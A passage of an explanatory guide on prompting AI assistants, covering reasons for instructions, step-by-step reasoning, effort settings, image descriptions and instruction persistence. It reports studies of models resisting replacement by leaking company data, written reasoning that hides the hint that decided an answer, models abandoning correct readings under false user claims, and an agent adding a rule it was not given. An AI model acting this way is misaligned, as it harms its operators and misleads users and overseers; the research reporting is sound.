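A stronger example comes from *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), in which an AI agent had to work out which people in a company's database were eligible for a task. When the prompt specified the purpose, the agent rejected records with blank or unconfirmed consent. In one run it also excluded three records marked as consented, because they had no consent date, although its instructions didn't require one. The agent could make such judgements in other runs too, but it acted on them only when the prompt specified the purpose. Specifying a purpose is close to stating a goal, however, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of explaining a single instruction.

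Some advice about giving reasons relies on research about people. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends giving AI agents a rationale for each rule, on the grounds that people comply more consistently with rules they understand. Models may do the same, but that needs to be tested separately.

The best-controlled comparison concerns training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two Qwen models on documents about a set of rules, then on example conversations. They wrote three versions of the rules:

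- five rules with no explanation;
- the same five rules with the reasons behind them;
- the same five rules with many detailed subrules, which made the text as long as the version with reasons.

The length matters because adding a reason also makes an instruction longer and more specific. Each model then played a company's email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company information. Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Reasons were better than subrules at stopping the models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted rules in this way 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. Qwen3 did so 6, 2 and 0 per cent of the time.

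Li and colleagues also showed how much the choice of reason can matter. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those tastes. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

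A reason given in a chat doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect may be much weaker than in these experiments. A reason also can't give the model a skill it lacks. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), three models played poker, and putting the rule for a good decision into the prompt didn't reliably make them follow it. Claude Haiku knew the rule but had difficulty applying it.

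Participants in the study of blind users found stating reasons the hardest technique to grasp, but giving a reason can be as simple as adding "because" to an instruction. Any important exception is also worth stating, as in "Only tell me about the soup, because that's all I need, but warn me about anything I could knock over."

### Why written steps can help

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If its reply begins with the answer, it has to work out the whole answer before it writes anything. If it writes down intermediate results first, each later token requires only a small step.

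*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water does the mixture contain? The remaining 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the answer is 15 litres.

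Mathstral, a small maths model, went through these steps and got the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, began with "16 liters". It then calculated the correct 15 litres, but subtracted the spilled litre a second time, made further mistakes and finally repeated its original answer. The researchers chose the problem to show this difference, and Llama sometimes does better.

The example shows why the order of a request can matter. If a model hasn't reasoned beforehand, "Give me the answer and explain it" encourages it to answer first, so the explanation comes too late to improve the answer. "Work it out, then give me the answer" avoids this by asking for the reasoning first.

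In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples with written steps. This raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school maths problems from 18 to 57 per cent. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without any examples, raised another model's score on the same problems from 10 to 41 per cent.

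The technique became common advice for all kinds of questions, but Sprague and colleagues, in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), found large gains mainly in maths and logic. They combined published results with their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, models did almost as well by answering straight away, unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign, which usually indicates a calculation. Written steps helped models carry out calculations, but dedicated software did this better. For a long sum, a user may therefore get a better answer by having the assistant run a program, if it can.

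In Kumar and Dobariya's tests of tone, three of the four models scored several points higher on MMLU with written reasoning, which suggests a wider benefit. However, MMLU's maths questions or other differences between the prompts may explain some of that gain.

The phrase also does less for models that already write out their steps. On the same school maths problems, Pushkin and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's score from 67.3 to 81.4 per cent, but Mathstral's only from 83.8 to 86.1 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 88.6 to 90.9. They put the phrase at the start of the model's own reply, which a chat user normally can't do. When given worked examples written by people, Mathstral scored at most 74.2 per cent. The researchers think that adapting to the examples' style and format distracted the model, so a user who supplies a sample solution may get a familiar layout but worse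 reasoning.

### Asking each question 25 times

Step-by-step prompts can make answers less consistent, an important drawback that a single test can miss. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), a report from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues gave eight models 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times in each of three ways: with an instruction to answer directly without thinking, with the instruction "Think step by step", and with no added instruction.

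The table compares step-by-step answers with direct ones. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5% | Significant fall |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | −17.2% |
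| GPT-4o mini | +4.4%, possibly chance | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1% | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9% | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3% | −13.1% |

Average accuracy rose for all five ordinary models, but three of them became less likely to get a question right on every attempt. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped with difficult questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones.

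If a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly each time, its chance of getting all 25 answers right is $p^{25}$, which is 78 per cent when $p$ is 0.99 but only 47 per cent when $p$ is 0.97. A small increase in careless errors can therefore cause a large fall in the last column. Someone who asks a question once would barely notice the extra errors, but they might matter a great deal to a company that processes thousands of similar forms.

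The step-by-step instruction also made ordinary models take 35 to 600 per cent longer than they did to answer directly, which added about 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning models took 20 to 80 per cent longer, or about 10 to 20 extra seconds, and their average gains were around 3 per cent at best.

The comparison with direct answers makes the phrase look more useful than it is in an ordinary chat. Many of the models already wrote out some reasoning without being asked, so a user who says nothing gets part of the benefit. The greater risk is asking an ordinary model for "just the answer", because this can suppress its usual reasoning. A user who finds the reasoning tedious to read or listen to can instead ask for the result in a clearly marked last line.

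### Effort settings

Many assistants now have a menu where users can choose how much the model reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users in late November 2026 could choose Instant, Medium, High, Extra High or Pro, although the cheaper plans lacked the top two. People on the Free and Go plans had a single option, Think, for harder questions. Claude's levels run from Low to Max, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Google has moved towards a simpler menu. Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change makes it easier to set up thinking* (2026) reported in July that the Gemini app now showed only "Extended Thinking".

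Anthropic says that at higher effort, Claude thinks longer, uses tools more and checks more before its first reply, which also uses up the user's allowance faster. At lower effort, the model keeps its knowledge and abilities but has less time to plan and verify, so Anthropic suggests lowering the effort on a strong model before switching to a weaker one.

These settings now do much of what chain-of-thought prompts used to do. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its older reasoning models such as o3, calls requests to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning" unnecessary and warns that asking a model to "think step by step" can sometimes make results worse. Anthropic now treats such prompts as a fallback for when Claude's thinking is turned off, and several of its newest models don't allow turning it off. Some Claude models may decline a request to write out their reasoning.

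A typed request for less reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic told Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, the model still reasoned at effort settings of medium and above. A user who wants a faster answer from it has to lower the effort setting.

AI companies now recommend describing the result more than the method. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers to state the expected outcome and what counts as success, and to avoid step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Anthropic finds that a general prompt such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by hand. Someone planning a journey could give the arrival time, the budget and the need for step-free access, and let the model decide what order to search in.

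More reasoning effort doesn't always improve the answer enough to justify the wait. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) varied only a model's reasoning level while it processed short queues of office tasks, and concluded that low effort was enough. In one queue, the model had to complete four invoices and set aside a fifth that had no contract, without using a forbidden tool that would have pushed it through. Nunes and colleagues found that higher effort made no detectable difference to how most reasoning models applied rules such as the ban on dogs, although GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat more weight to a rule's purpose.

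Too much effort can lower the quality of an answer. Anthropic warns that Claude may reach a correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it. Anthropic suggests lowering the effort setting when answers get longer without improving in content, and raising it when Claude misses instructions or leaves work unfinished.

### Tasks where reasoning makes the answer worse

Reasoning can make a model follow simple instructions less reliably. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models on requirements that a program could check, and on more complicated combinations of requirements. Chain-of-thought prompts consistently lowered accuracy on both. After writing several paragraphs of working, a model may miss a small formatting requirement. Reasoning can also help with such requirements, as it does with word counts.

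Users can also ask the assistant to check its finished answer against the requirements, which is more specific than asking it to think. Anthropic says this catches errors reliably, especially in coding and maths. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may waste time checking again.

Asking a reasoning model to explain itself may also duplicate work it has already done. In *WordPolo* (2026), o4-mini tried to find a hidden word using feedback on the meaning of its guesses. It solved 31 of 50 puzzles when it only had to guess, and 24 when it had to explain each guess before making it. With so few puzzles, the difference may be partly chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations help.

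A short explanation sometimes works better than a long one. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had models choose between risky options and measured how closely their choices matched those of a perfectly rational economic agent. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most of the conversational models more rational, and asking for full mathematical reasoning often worked less well than asking for one sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, became less rational with either kind of explanation. The paper suggests that models not trained for mathematical reasoning may write more without reasoning better.

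Asking a model to quote the relevant evidence first doesn't necessarily make its answer more accurate. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested this with five models, which had to quote the most relevant clause before deciding whether a case complied with regulations. No model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases the method was supposed to help with. Anthropic still recommends asking Claude for quotations before it works on long documents, where finding the right passage is a larger part of the task. A quotation also gives the user something to look up, even if the model's conclusion is no more accurate.

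### Splitting a task into parts

A user can ask for each step separately instead of asking the model to reason in steps, as nine participants in the study of blind users did while keeping their diaries. According to Anthropic, current Claude models handle most multi-step tasks internally, but splitting a task is still useful when someone needs to inspect the intermediate results or keep to a particular order.

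Suppose a user wants to know how much protein is in a whole box of soup mix. If the assistant answers "48 grams", the user can't tell whether it misread the label or multiplied wrongly. If the user asks separately for the protein per serving and the number of servings, the assistant might answer 12 grams and four servings. The user can then ask a sighted person to confirm either number, or recognise that the box can't hold four servings. The multiplication is easy to check without the assistant.

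A user who splits a question across several messages can still give all the relevant facts in the first one and ask for only the first part of the answer. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, spreading the facts across messages greatly lowered models' scores.

Splitting a task into steps also allows a separate review. Anthropic describes a common sequence in which Claude writes a draft, reviews it against stated criteria and then revises it. For a letter to a landlord, the criteria might be that it mentions both broken radiators, gives the dates and asks for a reply by Friday. A user who sees the review before the revision can reject bad criticisms before Claude acts on them.

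### How far to trust the displayed reasoning

Many assistants show some of their reasoning, and users can ask any assistant to explain an answer. The reasoning and the explanation can both help a user find mistakes, but neither is a reliable record of what produced the answer.

The reasoning users see may be incomplete. Claude's "Thinking" section shows a summary, which Anthropic sometimes cuts short if its safety systems detect potentially risky information. In 2024, OpenAI chose to hide the raw reasoning of its first reasoning models. According to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the company wanted its models to be able to reason about safety rules without exposing material that broke them. It also wanted to protect a competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning.

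Reasoning that looks complete can still omit what decided the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to one option. When a model chose that option only with the hint, the hint must have decided the answer, yet it did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

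A user's suggestion can act as a hint in the same way. If the app had said it had reread the price tag after P7 suggested a lower price for the dog bed, that wouldn't have proved it really had.

Explanations that users request after an answer have a similar weakness. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined the responses models gave when asked to justify abandoning correct answers. Most of the 3,578 justifications were after-the-fact arguments based on the content of the question. Some cited other people's opinions or a consensus, although nothing in the prompt supported this.

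A user can still check the displayed steps as an argument. Two-thirds of 9 litres is 6 litres, whatever led the model to write it. If a step is wrong, the user can correct it, but correcting the arithmetic won't help if the error came from something else, such as a blurred label that the model misread.

To find out whether a detail influenced an answer, the user has to change that detail. P7 could have sent the photograph in several new chats and asked for the price without suggesting one. Even if the answers had agreed, the assistant might have misread the tag the same way each time.

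## Can a description in words stand in for a picture?

A description can replace a picture if it includes the detail the answer depends on, and experts' descriptions have sometimes led to better answers than the pictures did. Users also add descriptions to a picture to tell the model what to look for, such as a green, round keychain. This is risky because models often rely on a false description over what the picture shows.

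### What a description leaves out

Suppose a whiteboard lists four dates for a class, 3, 10, 17 and 24 March, and the teacher has crossed out the middle two because those classes are cancelled. Someone tells a model that the whiteboard lists classes on those four dates and asks which days to keep free. The model names all four. Everything in the description was true, but nothing in it suggested that any dates were crossed out. The same description would have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know which month the classes were in.

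Descriptions written by models lose details of this kind. *Read Before You Use* (2026) replaced the images with captions in 245 stored items that contained the answer to a question. The full answer remained in 61 per cent of the items when GPT-4o mini wrote the captions and in 67 per cent when the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B did. One pair of captions omitted that dates on a whiteboard were crossed out. Others missed a small loading symbol on a screen and the seeds in a game character's hand.

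Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, ran a larger test with 657 images, including phone photographs, tax forms and product pages. Models described each image, and a text-only model used the description to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions. Scores were lower with descriptions than with the images themselves, by 9 to 16 per cent for strong commercial models and 11 to 32 per cent for open models. A model that answers questions about a photograph well may still describe it badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored about one point apart on standard questions about images, but their descriptions differed far more in usefulness.

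The models in this test wrote their descriptions without access to the questions, so they could not tailor the descriptions to them. Describing a chart is easier for someone who only wants to ask one question about it.

### Captions for models that could not see

Before most language models accepted images, researchers gave them captions instead. *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (2021) used one program to caption a photograph and GPT-3, a text-only model, to answer questions about it. In one example, the caption described people with umbrellas in a snowy car park, and the question was how warm it can be in such weather. The only detail GPT-3 needed from the photograph was that it was snowing, because it had learned about freezing point in training. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) found that on questions like this, which require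 outside knowledge, a text model's better reasoning made up for the information lost in the caption.

A general caption was less useful when the question was about a small detail. *CapWAP* (2020) trained a captioning program on the kinds of questions people ask. On photographs taken by blind people, its captions led to exactly the right answer 16.5 percentage points more often than the best general captions did. *PromptCap* (2022) gave the captioning program the question itself. If the question was about the complementary colour of a red object, the program would include the object's colour in the caption, and GPT-3 could work out that the answer was green. People can do the same by deciding on their question before they describe the picture.

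### Why text has sometimes beaten the image

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT in autumn 2023 on 106 bone and muscle cases from a radiology journal's quiz (*ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*). ChatGPT made the right diagnosis in 43 per cent of cases when given the patient's history and a written account of what the scans showed. A version with vision, given the history and the scans themselves, was right in 8 per cent. Two radiologists who worked from the scans were right in 41 and 53 per cent.

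The text did better because its writers had already picked out the abnormal area, ignored everything normal and put the finding into medical terms. They probably also knew the diagnosis, since the descriptions came from the quiz's answer pages, although the researchers removed the diagnosis from the text. A patient who describes their own rash has none of these advantages and may leave out the feature that distinguishes an infection from an allergy.

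*When Can Text Replace Vision?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the quality of a description from the model's ability to use it. The researchers asked 720 questions about 240 flowcharts, such as which boxes come directly after box D. Qwen3.5-122B answered from the image, from a description it had written, or from the data used to draw the chart.

| Input | All 720 questions | Without 124 questions about "connectedTo" |
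|---|---|---|
| Image | 27–29% | 33–35% |
| The model's own description | 23% | 28% |
| Data behind the chart | 87% | 85% |

Some questions unfairly favored the data, because it contained names for connections, such as "connectedTo", that often didn't appear in the picture. The last column excludes the 124 questions with that answer from the published counts, and the gap hardly shrinks. The results for images are ranges because 11 replies are missing.

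The model could reason about a flowchart once it had the connections in text, but it was bad at reading them from the picture. Describing the picture to itself first didn't help, because any arrow it missed was also missing from the description. If the description of box D includes its arrow to A but not its arrow to B, the model will name only A. When Zhang and colleagues edited the data, changing a single connection that the answer depended on nearly eliminated the original answer, while changing one elsewhere mostly left it intact.

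Someone with a question about a chart should therefore paste in the spreadsheet behind it, if they have it, instead of asking the assistant to describe the chart first. This matters most for complicated charts. The gap between the model's results with the data and with its own description grew from 39 points for flowcharts with up to ten boxes to 85 points for those with 21 to 40. On diagrams of short programs and logic circuits, the model did almost perfectly with both images and its own descriptions, once the researchers had it redo any descriptions that were cut off or badly formatted.

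Models also seem to handle text better than images when both contain the same information. According to *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), they are considerably less accurate at counting objects in an image than words in a list, and on average the two versions of a task share only 18 per cent of the model components they use. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of the same things. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with several, though reasoning models lost less than others. Adding blank pictures to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra length didn't cause the drop.

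### Maths problems with and without diagrams

Models show the same weakness on visual maths problems, but the gap has narrowed for some. In *MathVerse* (2024), most models did better when researchers removed the diagram and left a full written version of the problem. Qwen-VL-Max, for example, gained 5.1 points. In *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT-5 solved 79.9 per cent of problems given as text and 73.9 per cent of the same problems given as images. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the difference was about one point.

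Other tests strongly favour the image. On the geometry problems in *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), the best score was 77.6 per cent with images and 42.0 per cent with text alone. In *NoReGeo* (2026), adding a full diagram to the text helped on nearly all the simple geometry tasks. These results don't necessarily contradict the others, because a diagram adds most when the text leaves something out or would make the model work out a layout that is obvious from the picture.

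Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *ChitraMiti*, tested how good a description has to be. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to write detailed descriptions of geometry diagrams from a synthetic collection and from school textbooks, following a fixed list of 15 attributes. They gave five models the diagram, the description or both. With the description alone, every model scored within 3.5 points of its result with both. On the synthetic diagrams, Gemma-4-26B scored 34.0 per cent with the description alone and with both, compared with 28.7 per cent with the diagram alone. The scores were low partly because models could write only 64 tokens per answer, which left little room for working.

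When the researchers then removed the numbers from the descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 29.1 to 19.2 per cent. Without the words for how the parts of the figure were related, it fell to 16.7 per cent. So a user describing a triangle inside a circle may get a better answer by saying which corners touch the circle as well as how long the sides are.

### How well newer models read scans

In 2024, *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo* reported scores on Japan's radiology board exam of 45 per cent with the images and 41 per cent without them, a difference that could be chance. The reasoning model o3 later scored 72 per cent with the images and 67 per cent without them, according to *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, but the images still made no significant difference.

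*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on 327 of the exam's questions.

| Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% |

All the gains except GPT-5.1's were unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, the researchers swapped the images between questions. On the 94 questions from the 2025 exam, Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with none and 65 with images from other questions, so it was using what the images showed. Five newly qualified radiologists scored between 65 and 83 per cent on that exam, below Gemini's 88 per cent. But seven of Gemini's 13 worst-rated accounts of the images described an abnormality that wasn't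 there.

The condition without images left out the images without adding descriptions of them, so this exam can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would do even better with an expert's written findings. It does show that a user no longer needs an expert to describe a scan before a model can use it.

Photographs can add a lot to a written account, too. In *Vision-based diagnostic gain of ChatGPT-5 and gemini 2.5 pro*, adding images to written cases of mouth lesions raised ChatGPT-5's accuracy by 20 to 26 points for three of the four types of lesion. Someone with a rash would therefore do well to send a clear photograph and describe what it can't show, such as how long the rash has been there and whether it itches.

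Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, found that models diagnosed 625 difficult cases best when they had the patient's records, the images and a caption for each image. The captions gave only basic facts, such as the type of scan and the part of the body, because the researchers had removed any medical interpretation. With captions from other patients' images, the models did worse than with no captions.

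### Finding an object from its description

When a user asks a model to find the keys on a green, round keychain, the model has to pick out the object in a picture that matches the phrase. Researchers call this task referring expression comprehension. Models do well on older tests of it, but *Ref-Adv* (2026) argues that those tests are too easy because many of their pictures contain few similar objects, which lets a model ignore most of the phrase. If the picture shows only one set of keys, for example, the word "keys" is enough. Models did markedly worse when *Ref-Adv* tested them on pictures that contained similar objects, using phrases that gave only the clues needed to identify the right one.

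*GroundingME* (2025) tested 25 models on telling apart very similar objects, following complicated descriptions of position, finding tiny or partly hidden objects, and recognising when nothing in the picture matched the description. The best model got 45.1 per cent right overall, and most models scored zero on descriptions that matched nothing. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) also found that most models marked a place in the picture when the object was absent, and attributed this to training on examples that always contained the object. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (August 2026) still described the problem as unresolved.

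These tests usually require the model to mark a location, which may make it harder than in a chat to say that the object isn't there. But ordinary questions can also mislead models. *MMDT* (2025) asked about objects that weren't in the photograph, and GPT-4o was more likely than the older GPT-4V to go along with the false assumption.

A person looking for their keys could start with "Are there any keys in this photo?" and mention the keychain only if the answer is yes. They could also leave out one detail, such as the raised letters on the keychain, because the model may just repeat what they mention. If they describe the keychain only as green and round and then ask what is on its surface, a reply that mentions raised letters is good evidence that the model has found the right one.

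### When the description is false

A single false message can make a model abandon a correct reading of a picture. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 920 questions about photographs that all 11 of their models answered correctly. They then sent a message in which they argued for a wrong answer, for example that the highest bird in a photograph was sitting when it was actually flying. Average accuracy fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85 per cent of its right answers, GPT-4o 70 per cent and GPT-4o mini 16 per cent.

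The most misleading kind of message differed between models. GPT-4o kept only 26 per cent of its right answers after simple insistence on a wrong one, but at least 80 per cent after a false argument, a claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was most vulnerable to the false arguments. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning; with it on, some models might have examined the photograph more carefully. The messages were also designed to persuade, so an honest user who misremembers the colour of a bottle cap may mislead the models less.

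But written information can override an image even when it contains no argument. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether each of a thousand chest X-rays was normal. Half were, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the two strongest models.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
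|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |
| Written report alone | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray with its own report | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray with a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% | 17% |

When given the wrong report, the models did far worse than chance because they usually followed the text. Replacing the X-ray while keeping the original report hardly changed their answers. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference either.

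The good results with reports alone are less impressive than they seem, because a program extracted the diagnoses that counted as correct from such reports. *ModaLens* (2026) points out the same problem in its own data, where a model's accuracy was 77 per cent with the report alone and 72 per cent with the report and the image. The drop shows only that the image moved the model's answers away from the report, and in some cases the changed answers may have been right. But the source of the diagnoses doesn't explain the effect of the wrong reports, since the models were also given the correct X-ray and usually followed the other patient's text.

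Even a small mistake in a description can lower a model's accuracy. When Reza and colleagues changed one spatial relation in a geometry description and left the diagram unchanged, the five models' accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points.

Users who aren't sure of a detail are safer asking an open question than stating the detail. P11 identified his sanitiser by its blue cap. If he had remembered the colour wrongly, the app could have picked the wrong bottle or reported a blue cap that wasn't there. Asking what was written on each bottle's label would have avoided this, if the labels were in view.

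### Showing an example instead

Users can't describe an object if they don't know what it looks like, which is probably why the blind participants liked describing objects in the lab but rarely did it at home. People also want different amounts of visual detail. According to Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, P11, who lost his sight later in life, wanted to know the exact shade of his clothes, while P10, who was blind from birth, was more interested in broad colours such as black and red.

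An example photograph avoids the need for words. *Personalization Toolkit* (2025) illustrates the difference with a robot helper that has to fetch a cup. Without an example, the user has to ask for "the cup with an animal face". With one, they can ask for "my cup". The system works in four steps:

1. It stores the visual features of the cup from the example photograph, along with its name.
2. In a new photograph, it picks out all the objects that might be the cup.
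3. It compares their features with the stored ones and chooses the closest match.
4. It draws a box around that object and passes the marked photograph and the name to a vision-language model.

Some models can do the comparison themselves. *Ego* (2026) places visual information from one or more example photographs in the model's context, together with the object's name, so that the model can recognise the object in new images or videos without any change to its weights. In *Visual Textualization for Image Prompted Object Detection*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a few example images also helped models detect rare kinds of object that are hard to describe in words.

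A user could try this in a general assistant that accepts several images by sending a photograph of the keychain on its own, then one of the room, and asking whether the same keychain is in both. The first photograph has to show the keychain clearly, which can be difficult for someone who can't see the frame. It may help to put the keychain alone on a plain table and ask the assistant what the photograph shows before relying on it.

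If an app accepts only one image, the user can have an assistant describe a photograph in words and reuse the description later. The description needs to mention what sets the object apart, which models don't always do unprompted. For the robot tests in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), GPT-5.1 described one person's electric shaver as compact and matte black with a slightly curved handle, a description that would fit many shavers. A user could instead photograph two similar objects side by side and ask for the clearest difference between them, such as a scratch, a sticker or the colour of a cap.

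## How long does an instruction last, and what can override it?

An instruction can cover one reply, the rest of a conversation or all future chats. But models often stop following an instruction partway through a long conversation, and rules from the company or a developer can override it. A saved instruction can also affect unrelated answers.

Suppose a user's screen reader handles tables badly. "Write that again without the table" applies to one reply. "Don't use tables in this chat" applies to the whole conversation, because the instruction stays in the context. For future chats, the user has to save the instruction in the settings or ask the assistant to remember it. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends saving stable preferences, such as tone and format, and putting task details in the chat.

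### How saved text reaches the model

A saved instruction reaches the model through the context, in roughly these steps:

1. The user writes custom instructions in the settings, or asks the assistant in a chat to remember something.
2. When the user starts a new chat, the product places the custom instructions in the context, much as it does the system prompt.
3. If memory is on, the product may also look for relevant notes or past conversations and add what it finds.
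4. The model computes its reply from all of this text and the user's new message.

Custom instructions reach the model whether or not they are relevant, while memory depends on a search. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. ChatGPT may miss a preference that the user once mentioned in passing, so custom instructions are the safer place for anything that should always apply.

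The main assistants all offer some version of both.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions | Custom instructions, up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on paid plans such as Plus | "Instructions for Claude" | Saved info, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" |
| Memory | Saved memories and past chats, plus files and connected apps on some plans | Topics saved during chats, with a separate memory for each project | Past chats, plus connected Google apps for some subscribers |
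| Avoiding personalisation | A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Pausing memory in the settings | Turning Personal Intelligence off for one chat |

P9, a participant in the study of blind users, repeated the same questions whenever she photographed meat. She could save those questions once in any of these products instead of repeating them.

ChatGPT users who don't want to write instructions can choose a preset personality, such as Professional or Quirky. They can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. A personality mainly affects conversation. OpenAI says that if the user asks for an email or code, ChatGPT follows the instructions and context for that item and may not use the chosen personality.

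A saved preference can lapse because the company changes the product. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announced that Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets would disappear. Styles that users had written became skills, which are off until the user enables them. The user then has to call the skill in a conversation with a command, such as "/concise-pirate-style" for a style named "concise pirate".

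By default, Claude also doesn't save sensitive topics, including health, to memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude can remember for recipes once the user turns on a setting. Someone who assumes Claude already remembers their allergy could get an unsafe recipe.

Changing a saved preference can take more than one step. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the user may have to delete both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states both that edits to the instructions apply immediately to existing chats and that they apply only to future ones. Either way, the edits apply to a new chat.

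### Following an instruction for 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how long 11 models follow instructions such as "Don't use any pronouns". They took the instructions from real chats and left out those that models tend to follow without being told. Simulated users then asked everyday questions for 50 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. A reply succeeded only if it followed every instruction in force at the time.

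| Instructions | Average fall in success from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63 per cent fall is partly because the last reply had to meet three instructions and the first only one. But when the third instruction arrived at turn 11, success was also lower than in conversations with three instructions from the start. Users who know all their requirements therefore do better to give them together, as with the facts of a task.

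Some of the models could not hold all 50 turns in their context, so the program dropped the oldest messages, which could include the instruction. Dropped messages can't explain the fall in the last row, where every instruction in force was at most about 15 turns old. Scoring errors don't seem to explain it either. In a check, the model that judged the replies marked 11.5 per cent of compliant answers as failures, but it judged each reply separately, so its mistakes should not have become more common as a conversation went on.

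When the simulated user replaced an old instruction with a new one, success returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. Repeating the old instruction might have a similar effect, but the researchers tested only new ones.

Ten of the 11 models had openly available weights, and the other was one of Google's cheaper models, so the best current assistants may do better. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instructions in Portuguese, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 100 per cent on the first turn to 96 per cent on the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96 to 88 per cent, and Sabiá-3.1, a model specialised for Portuguese, fell from 97 to 70 per cent. But three turns are too few to show what happens in a long chat.

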